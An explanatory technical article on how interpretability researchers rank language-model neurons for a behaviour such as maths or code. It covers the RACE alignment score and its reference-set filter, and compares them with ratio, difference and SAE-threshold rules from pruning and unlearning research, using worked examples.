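# Separating behaviour-specific neurons from broadly active neurons with a reference set

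## Why a neuron ranking picks up general-purpose neurons

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words and word fragments) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers, each with thousands of small numerical units called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks compute their outputs, often want to know which neurons produce a particular behaviour, such as solving maths problems or writing Python. They commonly run the model on examples of the behaviour (the target set), score every neuron by how strongly it responds, and then switch off or amplify the highest-scoring neurons.

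A ranking of neurons for one behaviour also contains neurons that support nearly everything the model does. One remedy is reference-set filtering, in which researchers score the same neurons on other data, often general text, and drop those that score high there too. The name comes from *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a new way of scoring neurons. Both kinds of neuron appear in the ranking because of what neurons do inside a transformer and how researchers turn their activity into scores.

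### The residual stream and the writes to it

For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers as its running state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

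$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}, \qquad \mathbf{r}^{(0)} = \mathbf{e},$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedding, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ the attention output and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ the MLP output. No layer overwrites the stream. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities.

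The MLP output is itself a sum, with one term per neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_j .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, a single number that depends on the input, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a learned vector that is the same for every input. The product $a_j\mathbf{w}_j$ is the neuron's write to the stream. In older models, the activation measures how well the input matches one learned pattern. Newer models such as Llama multiply two such measurements together, but the sum has the same form.

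We can see what a neuron promotes by converting the stream into token probabilities right after the neuron's write. Geva and colleagues show that the write multiplies the unnormalised probability of a token $t$ by $\exp(a_j\,\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$, where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the token's vocabulary vector. The dot product is fixed for each token, so only the activation $a_j$ varies with the text. If $\mathbf{w}_j$ points towards the vector for a comma, a positive activation makes a comma more likely, whether the text is a proof or a recipe.

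Attention blocks can be split up in the same way. Each block has several heads, which gather information from other positions. The model joins their results into one vector $\mathbf{h}$ and multiplies it by an output matrix, so each entry $h_i$ scales one fixed column of that matrix. Wang and colleagues treat each entry, an attention output channel, as a neuron alongside the MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they study, therefore has 4,096 attention neurons and 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 590,000 in all.

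The word "neuron" fits MLP units better than attention channels. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, which singles out those coordinates. Nothing singles out the coordinates inside an attention head, so one could rotate them, undo the rotation in the output matrix, and get exactly the same model with different "neurons". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) typically reserves the word for coordinates that the architecture singles out. Using it for both kinds of channel is convenient, since both add a scaled fixed vector to the stream, but there is less reason to expect an attention channel to have a meaning of its own.

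### From scores to an intervention

An intervention study starts by scoring neurons. The simplest score is a neuron's average activation over the target set. Gradient-based scores instead estimate how much the neuron contributes to the correct answer. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2024) builds on a method that raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effect on the answer's probability. The RACE score measures how closely the neuron's write aligns with the whole block's output, without using raw activation or gradients, and gives higher scores to neurons that align reliably across the target set.

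The researcher then ranks the neurons by score and selects the top few. This ranking is often separate for each layer and block type, because scores at different depths are not on the same scale. The number of neurons selected is the budget, for example five per layer or the top 1 per cent.

Researchers then suppress or amplify the chosen neurons. Suppression means setting their activations to zero while the model runs, which removes their output. Some researchers instead replace each activation with its average over a dataset because, as Arora and colleagues note, the rest of the network may not normally receive a zero. Amplification means raising the activations. For example, Geva and colleagues picked ten MLP neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value to make the model's text less toxic.

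Finally the researcher measures what changed, on the target behaviour and on other tasks. Losses on the other tasks are the collateral damage. Accuracy on a benchmark is the most common measure, and three others recur in this literature:

- **Perplexity** is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.
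- **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the next-token probabilities before and after the intervention: $\sum_t P_{\text{before}}(t)\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(t)}{P_{\text{after}}(t)}$, usually averaged over positions. It can reveal a change in the model's predictions even when perplexity barely moves.
- **Jaccard overlap** compares two sets of neurons by dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union. Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or one third, not one half.

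### Why the top of the list is mixed

Like other English text, maths problems and the model's solutions contain articles, commas, line breaks and formatting marks. By default, RACE scores neurons at every token the model generates on a set of maths problems, and many of those tokens involve no mathematics.

Averaging contributions over tokens favours neurons that are always active. For example, a hypothetical neuron that helps keep the text grammatical might contribute 1 unit at every token, while another that carries out a step of algebra contributes 4 units, but only at one token in ten. Their averages are 1.0 and 0.4, so the grammar neuron ranks higher, even though the researcher is looking for the algebra neuron. A larger target set doesn't help, because the grammar neuron is just as active on the new problems. Rewarding steady contributions doesn't help either, because it penalises the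 algebra neuron for being active only occasionally.

A gradient-based score helps with this problem less than one might expect. It tracks the correct answer rather than mere activity, but the model has to give that answer in the right form, so neurons that handle the form can score highly too. Chen and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice and had the model reply only with a letter. Among the neurons that scored high on questions from unrelated fields, some promoted option letters such as "A" and "B", and others promoted words such as "and" and "the". The letter neurons look like a product of the test format, and a different format would presumably have brought up different ones.

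Researchers noticed early that neuron rankings can pick up general-purpose neurons. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a study of older translation networks, lists top-ranked neurons that track a word's position in the sentence or respond to punctuation and conjunctions. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), which looked for neurons that express particular facts, warns that a first list may include "false-positive" neurons that carry syntactic or lexical information instead.

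### Neurons with more than one role

Each imaginary neuron so far has had one function, but many real neurons seem to have several. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a city name". A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

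A leading explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a feature can be a direction that runs across many neurons, and a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

In a toy case with two neurons and three features, algebra produces the activations (1, 0), French (0, 1) and place names (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both algebra and place names. It correctly ranks near the top for algebra because it carries all of the algebra signal. But suppressing it also removes half of the place-name signal, so no choice of whole neurons separates the two features.

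This arrangement can cause interference. If algebra and French occur together, the activations are (1, 1), which points in the same direction as place names. Elhage and colleagues argue in their toy-model paper that networks can tolerate this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features then rarely occur together. They demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real models.

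*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition, which concerns how many features a set of dimensions holds, from polysemanticity, which is a property of a single neuron. Two features in two dimensions involve no superposition, but if their directions are diagonal to the neuron axes, both neurons will still respond to both features.

Researchers disagree about how bad this makes neurons as a unit of study. Arora and colleagues reject the common view that neurons are unusable, and argue that small sets of MLP neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a given task. Their position is compatible with polysemanticity, because a small set of neurons may be enough for one task while each of them also takes part in others.

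### Two errors that follow

One error is to attribute the behaviour to general-purpose neurons. A researcher who labels a grammar neuron a "maths neuron" has made a false claim about the model, even if they never intervene on it.

The other is untargeted damage. If a researcher suppresses the top neurons in an unfiltered maths ranking and maths accuracy falls to zero, the model may have lost its maths ability specifically, or it may no longer be able to write a coherent sentence. Only tests on other tasks can distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues saw general collapse when they suppressed more than a handful of unfiltered neurons per layer.

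The errors can occur separately. If other neurons can compensate for the loss of the grammar neuron, suppressing it may do no harm, but the label "maths neuron" is still wrong. In the toy case above, the researcher correctly credits the first neuron with algebra, but suppressing it also damages the model's handling of place names.

### Active, only active, needed

A neuron may be active on the target, active only on the target, or needed for the target. Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish these three properties. The imaginary neurons below show how a neuron can have some of these properties but not all when the target is maths.

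| Imaginary neuron | Active on maths | Active only on maths | Needed for maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes commas, with several backups | Yes | No | No |
| Tracks quantities in maths, recipes and news | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carries out a step of algebra, with no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to equations, but other neurons cancel its write | Yes | Yes | No |

A target ranking built on activity gives evidence about the first property. Adding a reference set gives evidence about the second, but only relative to the text in that set, because a neuron that is quiet on encyclopedia articles may be active on legal contracts. A neuron that scores high on the target set and low on the reference set is a specific neuron, and one that scores high on both is a shared neuron. A broadly active neuron scores high across many unrelated domains.

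Neither label shows whether the behaviour depends on the neuron. As Wang and colleagues note about their own score, a neuron can be strongly active while most of its write cancels against the writes of other neurons in the same block (last row of the table). A behaviour can also depend on a neuron that is not specific to it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) starts from neurons with a large causal effect on whether a verb agrees with its subject, then checks whether the same neurons matter for unrelated language tasks.

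Researchers have to intervene on a neuron to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and the result can still depend on which other neurons they suppress with it. If two neurons do the same job, suppressing both destroys the behaviour, but suppressing only one may change nothing, so neither would appear necessary when tested alone.

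## How reference-set filtering works

In reference-set filtering, Wang and colleagues apply the same scoring rule to the target set and the reference set. Scoring makes up most of the method, and filtering is a short final step.

### Which tokens count

RACE produces one value for each neuron at each token. The model writes complete answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. RACE records values at every token of the answers, but not at the tokens of the questions. On Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, this comes to 705,426 tokens for maths and 98,560 for code. Each token has the same weight, so a long solution influences the score more than a short one.

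The main reference set is WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On this set, the model reads existing text instead of writing its own, and RACE records values at every token. The reference set therefore differs from the maths problems in more than subject. A neuron that helps the model lay out an answer, with headings and numbered steps, will be active on maths problems but may not be on encyclopedia prose. A filter based on that prose could mistakenly keep it as a "maths neuron".

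### Alignment with the module's output

For a single token, take one attention or MLP block, which the RACE paper calls a module. Its update to the residual stream, $\Delta\mathbf{r}$, is the sum of its neurons' writes $\mathbf{v}_j = a_j\mathbf{w}_j$. RACE scales this update to length 1, which keeps only its direction, and measures how far each write extends in that direction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{\Delta\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\Delta\mathbf{r}\rVert}, \qquad e_j = \mathbf{v}_j\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} .$$

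The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The value $e_j$ is large and positive when the neuron's write is large and points the same way as the module's total output. It is near zero when the write is small or nearly perpendicular to that output, and negative when the write points against it.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a module has three neurons, with writes (3, 4), (2, −4) and (−1, 0). The writes add up to (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the neurons' values are 3, 2 and −1. The values always sum to the length of the module's output, which here is 4. The first two neurons also make large writes in the second dimension, but those parts cancel and don't count towards the values.

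The value $e_j$ is also the rate at which the update's length changes when one turns the neuron slightly up or down, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a researcher turns the neuron off. Removing the first neuron from the example leaves (1, −4). The update's length only goes from 4 to about 4.1, but its direction rotates by 76 degrees because the first neuron no longer cancels the second neuron's sideways write.

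Wang and colleagues reject comparing each write with the direction that favours the final answer token, because later layers can transform or erase what earlier layers write. They cite GELU-4L, a small model in which later attention heads and MLPs remove directions that earlier heads wrote to the stream. An early write can therefore appear to support an answer even though it is removed before the output. The comparison also tends to favour neurons in the last layers, whose writes are already close to the model's output.

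The local measure does not indicate whether the module's update helps with the task. A neuron can score highly by contributing to an update that only concerns punctuation, so RACE relies on the filter and later suppression tests to determine what matters for the behaviour.

### From token values to one score

RACE next has to turn tens of thousands of values per neuron into a single score. It treats them as noisy measurements of an underlying average $\mu_j$, and uses Bayesian statistics to estimate that average and the uncertainty around it. The starting assumption (the prior) is that the average is zero. With the paper's default settings, this assumption counts for as much as one extra observation. After $n$ tokens with a plain average of $\bar e_j$, the updated estimate, or posterior mean, is

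$$\mu_{n,j} = \frac{n\,\bar e_j}{n+1} .$$

A neuron has a high posterior mean only if its write agrees with the module's output strongly, often, or both. Values with opposite signs cancel in the average. Dividing by $n+1$ pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few observations, but makes almost no difference when there are many.

The uncertainty comes from the spread of the values. Writing $SS_j$ for the sum of their squared distances from the average, the default settings give

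$$\sigma_{\mu,j} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta_{n,j}}{(1+n/2)(1+n)}}, \qquad \beta_{n,j} = 1 + \frac{SS_j}{2} + \frac{n\,\bar e_j^{\,2}}{2(n+1)} .$$

This is large for a neuron whose values vary a lot, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. With many tokens it is close to the familiar standard error, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. The final score, which the paper calls Conservative Alignment Magnitude (CAM), subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the posterior mean and replaces any negative result with zero:

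$$\mathrm{CAM}_j = \max\left(0,\; \mu_{n,j} - t\,\sigma_{\mu,j}\right).$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.64 when $n$ is large. CAM is a lower credible bound, so under the model's assumptions there is a 95 per cent probability that the neuron's true average is at least as high as its CAM. A neuron gets a high score if its average is high and the data make a much lower true average unlikely.

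We can apply this to the two imaginary neurons from the previous section by treating their contributions as alignment values. The grammar neuron then has a value of 1 at every token, and the algebra neuron has a value of 4 at one token in ten.

| Imaginary neuron | Plain average | CAM after 10 tokens | CAM after 98,560 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, steady | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Algebra, occasional | 0.4 | 0 | 0.39 |

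After ten tokens, the algebra neuron has contributed only once, and its lower bound falls below zero. After the 98,560 tokens available for code, the penalty is only about 0.005 standard deviations for any neuron. The ranking is then nearly the same as one by plain average, and the grammar neuron still comes first.

Wang and colleagues want the score to reflect both the size of a neuron's contribution and its stability from one observation to the next. But CAM bounds the average contribution, which enough data can pin down precisely even for a very erratic neuron. Even ten programming tasks yield roughly 2,600 tokens, which reduces the penalty to only about 0.03 standard deviations. The formula also treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens in the same answer clearly aren't, so it understates the uncertainty.

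One alternative score in the paper divides a neuron's average by its standard deviation. This rewards stability more directly than CAM does, but it can give high scores to neurons that barely affect anything. For example, a very steady neuron with an average of only 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 scores 2, while the algebra neuron scores about 0.33. CAM avoids this problem because it stays in the units of the original contribution.

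The selection doesn't depend much on the prior, as the top 1 per cent of neurons kept a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.98 across a wide range of settings. The amount of data matters more. Wang and colleagues scored neurons on subsets of the 378 programming tasks and compared the top 1 per cent with the selection from the full set. For MLP neurons, the overlap was 0.58 with ten tasks, 0.82 with 100 and 0.89 with 200. For attention neurons, it rose faster, reaching 0.93 with 100 tasks. Some of this overlap is automatic because each subset is part of the full set. Comparing selections from two separate sets of tasks would be a harder test.

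### Why each layer has its own ranking

RACE ranks neurons separately for each layer and module type because CAM scores tend to rise with depth. A single list for the whole model would consist mostly of neurons from late layers. Wang and colleagues found much the same trend for maths and code, so the trend seems to come more from the architecture than from the task.

This is probably partly because the values in a module add up to the length of its update, so a module that makes longer updates has more to divide among its neurons. A neuron with a score of 2 in an early layer may account for a larger share of its layer's update than a neuron with a score of 5 in a late layer. Attention and MLP modules also have different numbers of neurons, which makes their scores hard to compare even within one layer.

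The researcher then takes the same number or percentage of neurons from every layer. In Qwen3-4B, 1 per cent of the 9,728 MLP neurons in a layer is 97 neurons, or about 3,500 across all 36 layers. The intervention therefore acts on every layer, including 97 neurons in any layer that has little or no role in the behaviour.

The equivalent number for attention is unclear. The paper's table of model dimensions lists 2,560 attention neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B, but the total of 497,664 neurons in its memory estimate implies 4,096. The lower figure is the width of the residual stream and looks like a mistake. One per cent would be 26 neurons if each layer has 2,560, or 41 if it has 4,096.

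### The exclusion list

After scoring both datasets, the researcher sets two budgets. The reference budget $K_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of neurons to exclude, and the selection budget $K_{\text{sel}}$ is the number to select. (The paper writes $M$ and $k$.) Within each layer and module, the filter works as follows:

1. Rank the neurons by their scores on the reference set and put the top $K_{\text{ref}}$ on an exclusion list.
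2. Rank the same neurons by their scores on the target set.
3. Go down the target ranking from the top, skip every neuron on the exclusion list, and stop after selecting $K_{\text{sel}}$ neurons.

Consider a layer with six neurons and a selection budget of two.

| Neuron | Target score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 |
| E | 3 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 0.2 |

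Without a filter, the method selects A and B, although A responds just as strongly to the reference text. The next table shows how the selection changes with the size of the exclusion list.

| Rule | Excluded | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | A, B |
| $K_{\text{ref}} = 2$ | A, E | B, C |
| $K_{\text{ref}} = 3$ | A, E, C | B, D |
| $K_{\text{ref}} = 4$ | A, E, C, B | D, F |
| Plain difference of the two top-2 sets | A, E | B |

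With $K_{\text{ref}} = 2$, the filter removes A, and C takes its place. Excluding E has no effect because E was too low in the target ranking to be selected anyway. With $K_{\text{ref}} = 3$, the filter also removes C, and D takes its place.

The last row shows an older, simpler rule from *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), which applies to individual weights rather than whole neurons. The method scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the input it receives, then finds the top K per cent in each layer for a maths dataset and for unrelated text. It keeps the weights that are in the top K per cent for maths but not for the unrelated text, and does not replace the ones it removes. In the example, the top two on the target are A and B and the top two on the reference are A and E, so only B remains.

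*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) still uses the plain difference to find maths-specific weights in several languages and measure how far they overlap. An advantage of this rule is that every weight it keeps was in the original top K per cent, but the number it keeps depends on how much the two sets share. If half of one language's top weights also rank high on the reference text, and only a fifth of another's do, the second language's filtered set will be 1.6 times as large as the first's. The Jaccard overlap between them then can't exceed 0.625, even if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. Unequal sizes are also a problem for interventions, since suppressing a larger set may do more damage simply because it contains more weights.

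Refilling removes that difference in size. As long as enough neurons remain outside the exclusion list, the filter returns exactly $K_{\text{sel}}$ of them, so a researcher can compare filtered and unfiltered selections of equal size. But the replacements come from further down the target ranking, so they respond less strongly to the target. In the example, C has a target score of 7, compared with 9 for A, and at $K_{\text{ref}} = 4$ the selection includes F, which has the lowest target score. If the exclusion list removes 40 of the top 97 neurons in a real layer, the search has to continue to at least rank 137.

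### The missing reference budget

The selection budget $K_{\text{sel}}$ sets the size of the intervention, while the reference budget $K_{\text{ref}}$ sets how strict the filter is. Wang and colleagues report $K_{\text{sel}}$ for each experiment. It is 1 per cent of neurons per layer in most of the filtered experiments, 5 per cent in some tests on a larger model, and ten neurons per layer in a test on one Python construct. They also try several values between 0.1 and 1 per cent. They define $K_{\text{ref}}$ as a top number or top percentage of the reference ranking, but do not report the value they used or compare different values.

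The paper doesn't confirm that the two percentages are equal, and the choice could matter a great deal. In one MLP layer of Qwen3-4B, a reference budget of 1 per cent excludes 97 neurons. A budget of 10 per cent excludes 973, which could in principle include every neuron in the target's top 1 per cent.

At a budget of zero, the filter excludes nothing, so the selection depends only on target scores. When the exclusion list covers all but $K_{\text{sel}}$ neurons, the selection is the $K_{\text{sel}}$ neurons with the lowest reference scores, however weakly they respond to the target. In the six-neuron example, this happens at $K_{\text{ref}} = 4$, which leaves only D and F, the two neurons with the lowest reference scores. Useful values lie between these extremes, and there is no obvious reason for the best value to be the same in every layer.

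Anyone trying to reproduce the results therefore has to choose a value for $K_{\text{ref}}$. If their results differ from the paper's, it will be hard to tell whether the method failed to replicate or their filter was stricter or looser than the original.

### What scoring costs

RACE takes little compute because it needs no gradients. The model already computes the activations and the module's update, so RACE mainly adds a comparison of the module's output vectors with one direction. Wang and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations on Qwen3-4B for a passage with 64 input tokens and 16 generated ones. The alignment step added 81.5 billion operations, 0.63 times as many as a forward pass (the model's ordinary computation from input to output). Two gradient-based methods, GxAct and AttnLRP, each added about 18.8 trillion, as many as roughly 144 forward passes.

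The paper's abstract describes this gap as three orders of magnitude, but the figures give a factor of about 230. The forward-pass baseline of 130 billion operations also seems to cover only the 16 generated tokens and not the 64 in the prompt, since a model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion operations per token. Counting all 80 tokens would make both multiples of the baseline about five times smaller but leave the factor of 230 unchanged.

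Scoring all 378 programming tasks took 587 seconds on a single consumer graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 4090) and used no measurable extra graphics memory. RACE can update its statistics as each token arrives, so it doesn't have to keep all the earlier values. Storing one number for each of the model's 497,664 neurons takes about 1 megabyte, compared with about 8 gigabytes for the model's weights.

Filtering requires a second scoring run, on the reference set, followed by a sort and a lookup that take almost no compute. A researcher who studies several behaviours in one model can reuse the same reference scores for all of them. Filtering takes little enough compute that the researcher can also try several reference sets or values of $K_{\text{ref}}$, and changing $K_{\text{ref}}$ requires no new scoring.

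### What the rule leaves out

The filter tests each neuron separately, but the researcher suppresses the selected neurons together. Suppose that B and D in the example are backups for each other. With $K_{\text{ref}} = 2$, the researcher suppresses B and C, and the behaviour survives because D is still active. With $K_{\text{ref}} = 3$, the researcher suppresses B and D, and the behaviour disappears. This happens because the stricter filter happened to select both backups, so it doesn't show that the filter found more specific neurons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss effects that depend on several neurons acting together, and the filter does not detect them either.

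The filter can also miss broadly active neurons because of the sign of their alignment. CAM replaces negative results with zero, so a neuron that consistently contributes against its module's output goes to the bottom of the ranking, however active it is. This keeps such neurons out of the selection on the target set and off the exclusion list on the reference set. A neuron with an average alignment of +6 on maths and −6 on Wikipedia text would pass the filter as specific to maths, even though its contributions are equally large on both. It arguably plays a different role in the two settings, but that is a weaker claim than saying it is inactive outside maths.

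The filter also ignores how far apart a neuron's two scores are. If we add a seventh neuron, G, with a target score of 90 and a reference score of 8, and set $K_{\text{ref}}$ to 2, the exclusion list becomes A and G, and the selection becomes B and C. The filter drops G, which responds eleven times as strongly to the target as to the reference, but keeps a neuron whose scores differ by a factor of less than two. Near the cutoff, a tiny difference in reference scores can determine whether the filter keeps a neuron.

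One practical benefit of using ranks is that the exclusion list would stay the same if every reference score doubled. This matters because the scores from the two runs may be on different scales. The model writes one kind of text and reads the other, and its updates may be longer in one case. Rules that use ratios, entropy or penalties can take the gap between scores into account, but they have to deal with any difference in scale.

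## Other rules for telling specific neurons from shared ones

Wang and colleagues' filter treats a neuron as shared if it ranks near the top on the reference set, no matter how much higher it scores on the target. Researchers working on pruning, unlearning and multilingual models use other rules. Some compare the sizes of a neuron's two scores. Others compare a neuron's activity across many questions, languages or subjects, so they need no separate reference set. The rules can pick different neurons from the same scores.

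### Set difference on individual weights

*Math Neurosurgery* takes the plain difference between two top lists. It borrows its scores from Wanda, a method that shrinks models by removing the weights that contribute least. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $j$ to neuron $i$, and let $\mathbf{X}_j$ hold the values of that input over all the tokens of a text. Wanda's score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert \mathbf{X}_j\rVert_2 ,$$

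where the second factor is the square root of the sum of the squared input values. A small weight can score high if its input is very active, and a large weight scores low if its input stays near zero.

Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores, whereas *Math Neurosurgery* looks for the highest. It adds up each weight's scores over a sample of texts before it makes the top-K lists for maths and for other text. The maths-specific weights are

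$$T_{\text{math}} = \mathrm{TopK}_{\text{math}} \setminus \mathrm{TopK}_{\text{non-math}} ,$$

where $\setminus$ means "without". The experiments try eight values of K, from 0.01 to 15 per cent.

A weight's size $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, so only the activity of its input can make the scores differ. Suppose one input has a total activity of 2 on maths and 1 on other text, and a weight needs a score of 10 to get onto either list.

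| Size of weight | Maths score | Other score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | On neither list |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | Maths-specific |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | Shared |

All three weights take the same input and are equally specialised, since each scores twice as high on maths as on other text. The rule keeps only the middle one, so a weight can count as shared simply because it is large.

### Ratios, differences and penalties

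A rule can also use the two scores directly instead of turning them into lists. The table below shows this for the six imaginary neurons from the previous section.

| Neuron | Target | Reference | Target ÷ reference | Target − reference | Target − half of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 1.75 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
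| E | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.5 |
| F | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When selecting two neurons, the ratio picks D and B, the difference picks B and D, and the half penalty picks B and C. None of them picks A, which ranks first without filtering.

The ratio ranks F third, although F has the lowest target score, because dividing one score by the other discards their magnitudes. A neuron that scores 0.001 on the target and 0.0001 on the reference would tie with D. A real layer has thousands of neurons, many of which do very little on either dataset, so a plain ratio could fill the top of the list with neurons that barely affect the model.

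The difference puts F fourth, because a neuron with a small target score can't have a large positive difference. But the ranking depends on how heavily the rule penalises the reference score. If we multiply the reference score by a factor before subtracting it, the top two neurons are A and B for factors below 0.4, B and C between 0.4 and about 0.57, and B and D between about 0.57 and 8.75. The half penalty picks C only because 0.5 falls in the narrow middle range.

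Differences also depend on the scale of the scores. If every reference score doubled, subtracting half the reference score would give the same result as the plain difference does now, so D would replace C. The ratios would all halve, which would keep their order the same, but a fixed cut-off such as "keep ratios above 5" would let fewer neurons through.

All three rules give the top rank to neuron G from the previous section (90 on the target, 8 on the reference), but the rank filter drops it.

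Ratios are common in unlearning research, which tries to remove a skill or a body of knowledge from a trained model. Researchers in this area call the target set the forget set and the reference set the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, rank neurons by

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n)+\epsilon} ,$$

where $I$ is one of four measures of importance: how often the activation is above zero, its average absolute value, its root mean square, or its standard deviation. They mostly use the average absolute value. They study MLP neurons and attention channels, as Wang and colleagues do.

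The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but a larger value also helps keep weakly active neurons from ranking too high. With $\epsilon = 1$, the ratios in the example become 4 for B, 3.3 for D and 1.4 for C, and F, which is third when $\epsilon$ is tiny, drops to fifth with 0.83. The right size depends on the scale of the activations, so a value that works in one layer may be too small to have much effect in another.

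Pochinkov and Schoots remove 2 per cent of the neurons, score the rest again in the damaged model, and repeat this up to 50 times. They rescore to find backup neurons, which sometimes take over when the main neuron is removed. A single ranking of the intact model would miss a backup that had been inactive until then.

In one experiment, the forget set was code and the retain set was general text without material from GitHub. In the largest OPT model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, when pruning had reduced next-token accuracy on general text by 5 per cent, it had reduced accuracy on code by around 35 per cent. The pruned neurons clearly mattered more for code, but it is harder to tell how much of this selectivity comes from dividing by the retain score. Pruning neurons chosen only for their high scores on code might also reduce accuracy more on code than on other text.

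A ranking still needs a cut-off, and a neuron just above it gets the same treatment as one far above it. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) addresses this problem for individual weights. The method selects weights whose importance to the forget set, relative to their general importance, exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. It then shrinks each selected weight more the higher its relative importance, so a borderline weight changes only slightly. *PruneForget* (2026) similarly scores groups of weights in vision models by their importance to the data to forget relative to the data to keep. It uses these scores to make the model smaller and remove the influence of the data to forget at the same time.

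### Thresholds on sparse-autoencoder features

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers apply these rules to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is a feature with its own activation, which is zero on most tokens. Some features are active on nearly any text, so researchers still have to separate the specific ones from the shared ones, as with neurons.

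Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. For each feature, they measured the fraction of tokens on which it is active, both in text about the dangerous material and in Wikipedia articles. They discarded every feature above a fixed limit on the Wikipedia text, such as 1 per cent of tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they are active on the forget set. If $q_F$ and $q_R$ are the two fractions, the rule is

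$$\text{keep } j \text{ if } q_R(j) \le 0.01, \text{ then rank by } q_F(j).$$

This rule is close to the filter of Wang and colleagues, but it uses an absolute limit instead of a rank. If only a few features are active on more than 1 per cent of Wikipedia tokens, it excludes only those few, whereas a rank filter always excludes a set number. Both rules have a sharp cutoff. Under the absolute limit, a feature active on 60 per cent of the forget tokens and 1.1 per cent of the retain tokens is excluded, while one active on 3 per cent and 0.9 per cent passes.

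In a case study of one selected feature, setting its activation to zero had no noticeable effect, so Farrell and colleagues set active features to negative values instead. Doing this to several features at once could remove a significant part of the knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method.

The later paper *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) keeps the rule's two steps but replaces the Wikipedia articles with a retain set from the biology benchmark and uses a much lower limit, such as 0.01 per cent of tokens.

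Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use a ratio as the gate. Their scores are average squared activations. As *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) writes the ratio out,

$$\rho_j = \frac{\text{forget score}_j}{\max(\text{retain score}_j,\ \varepsilon)} .$$

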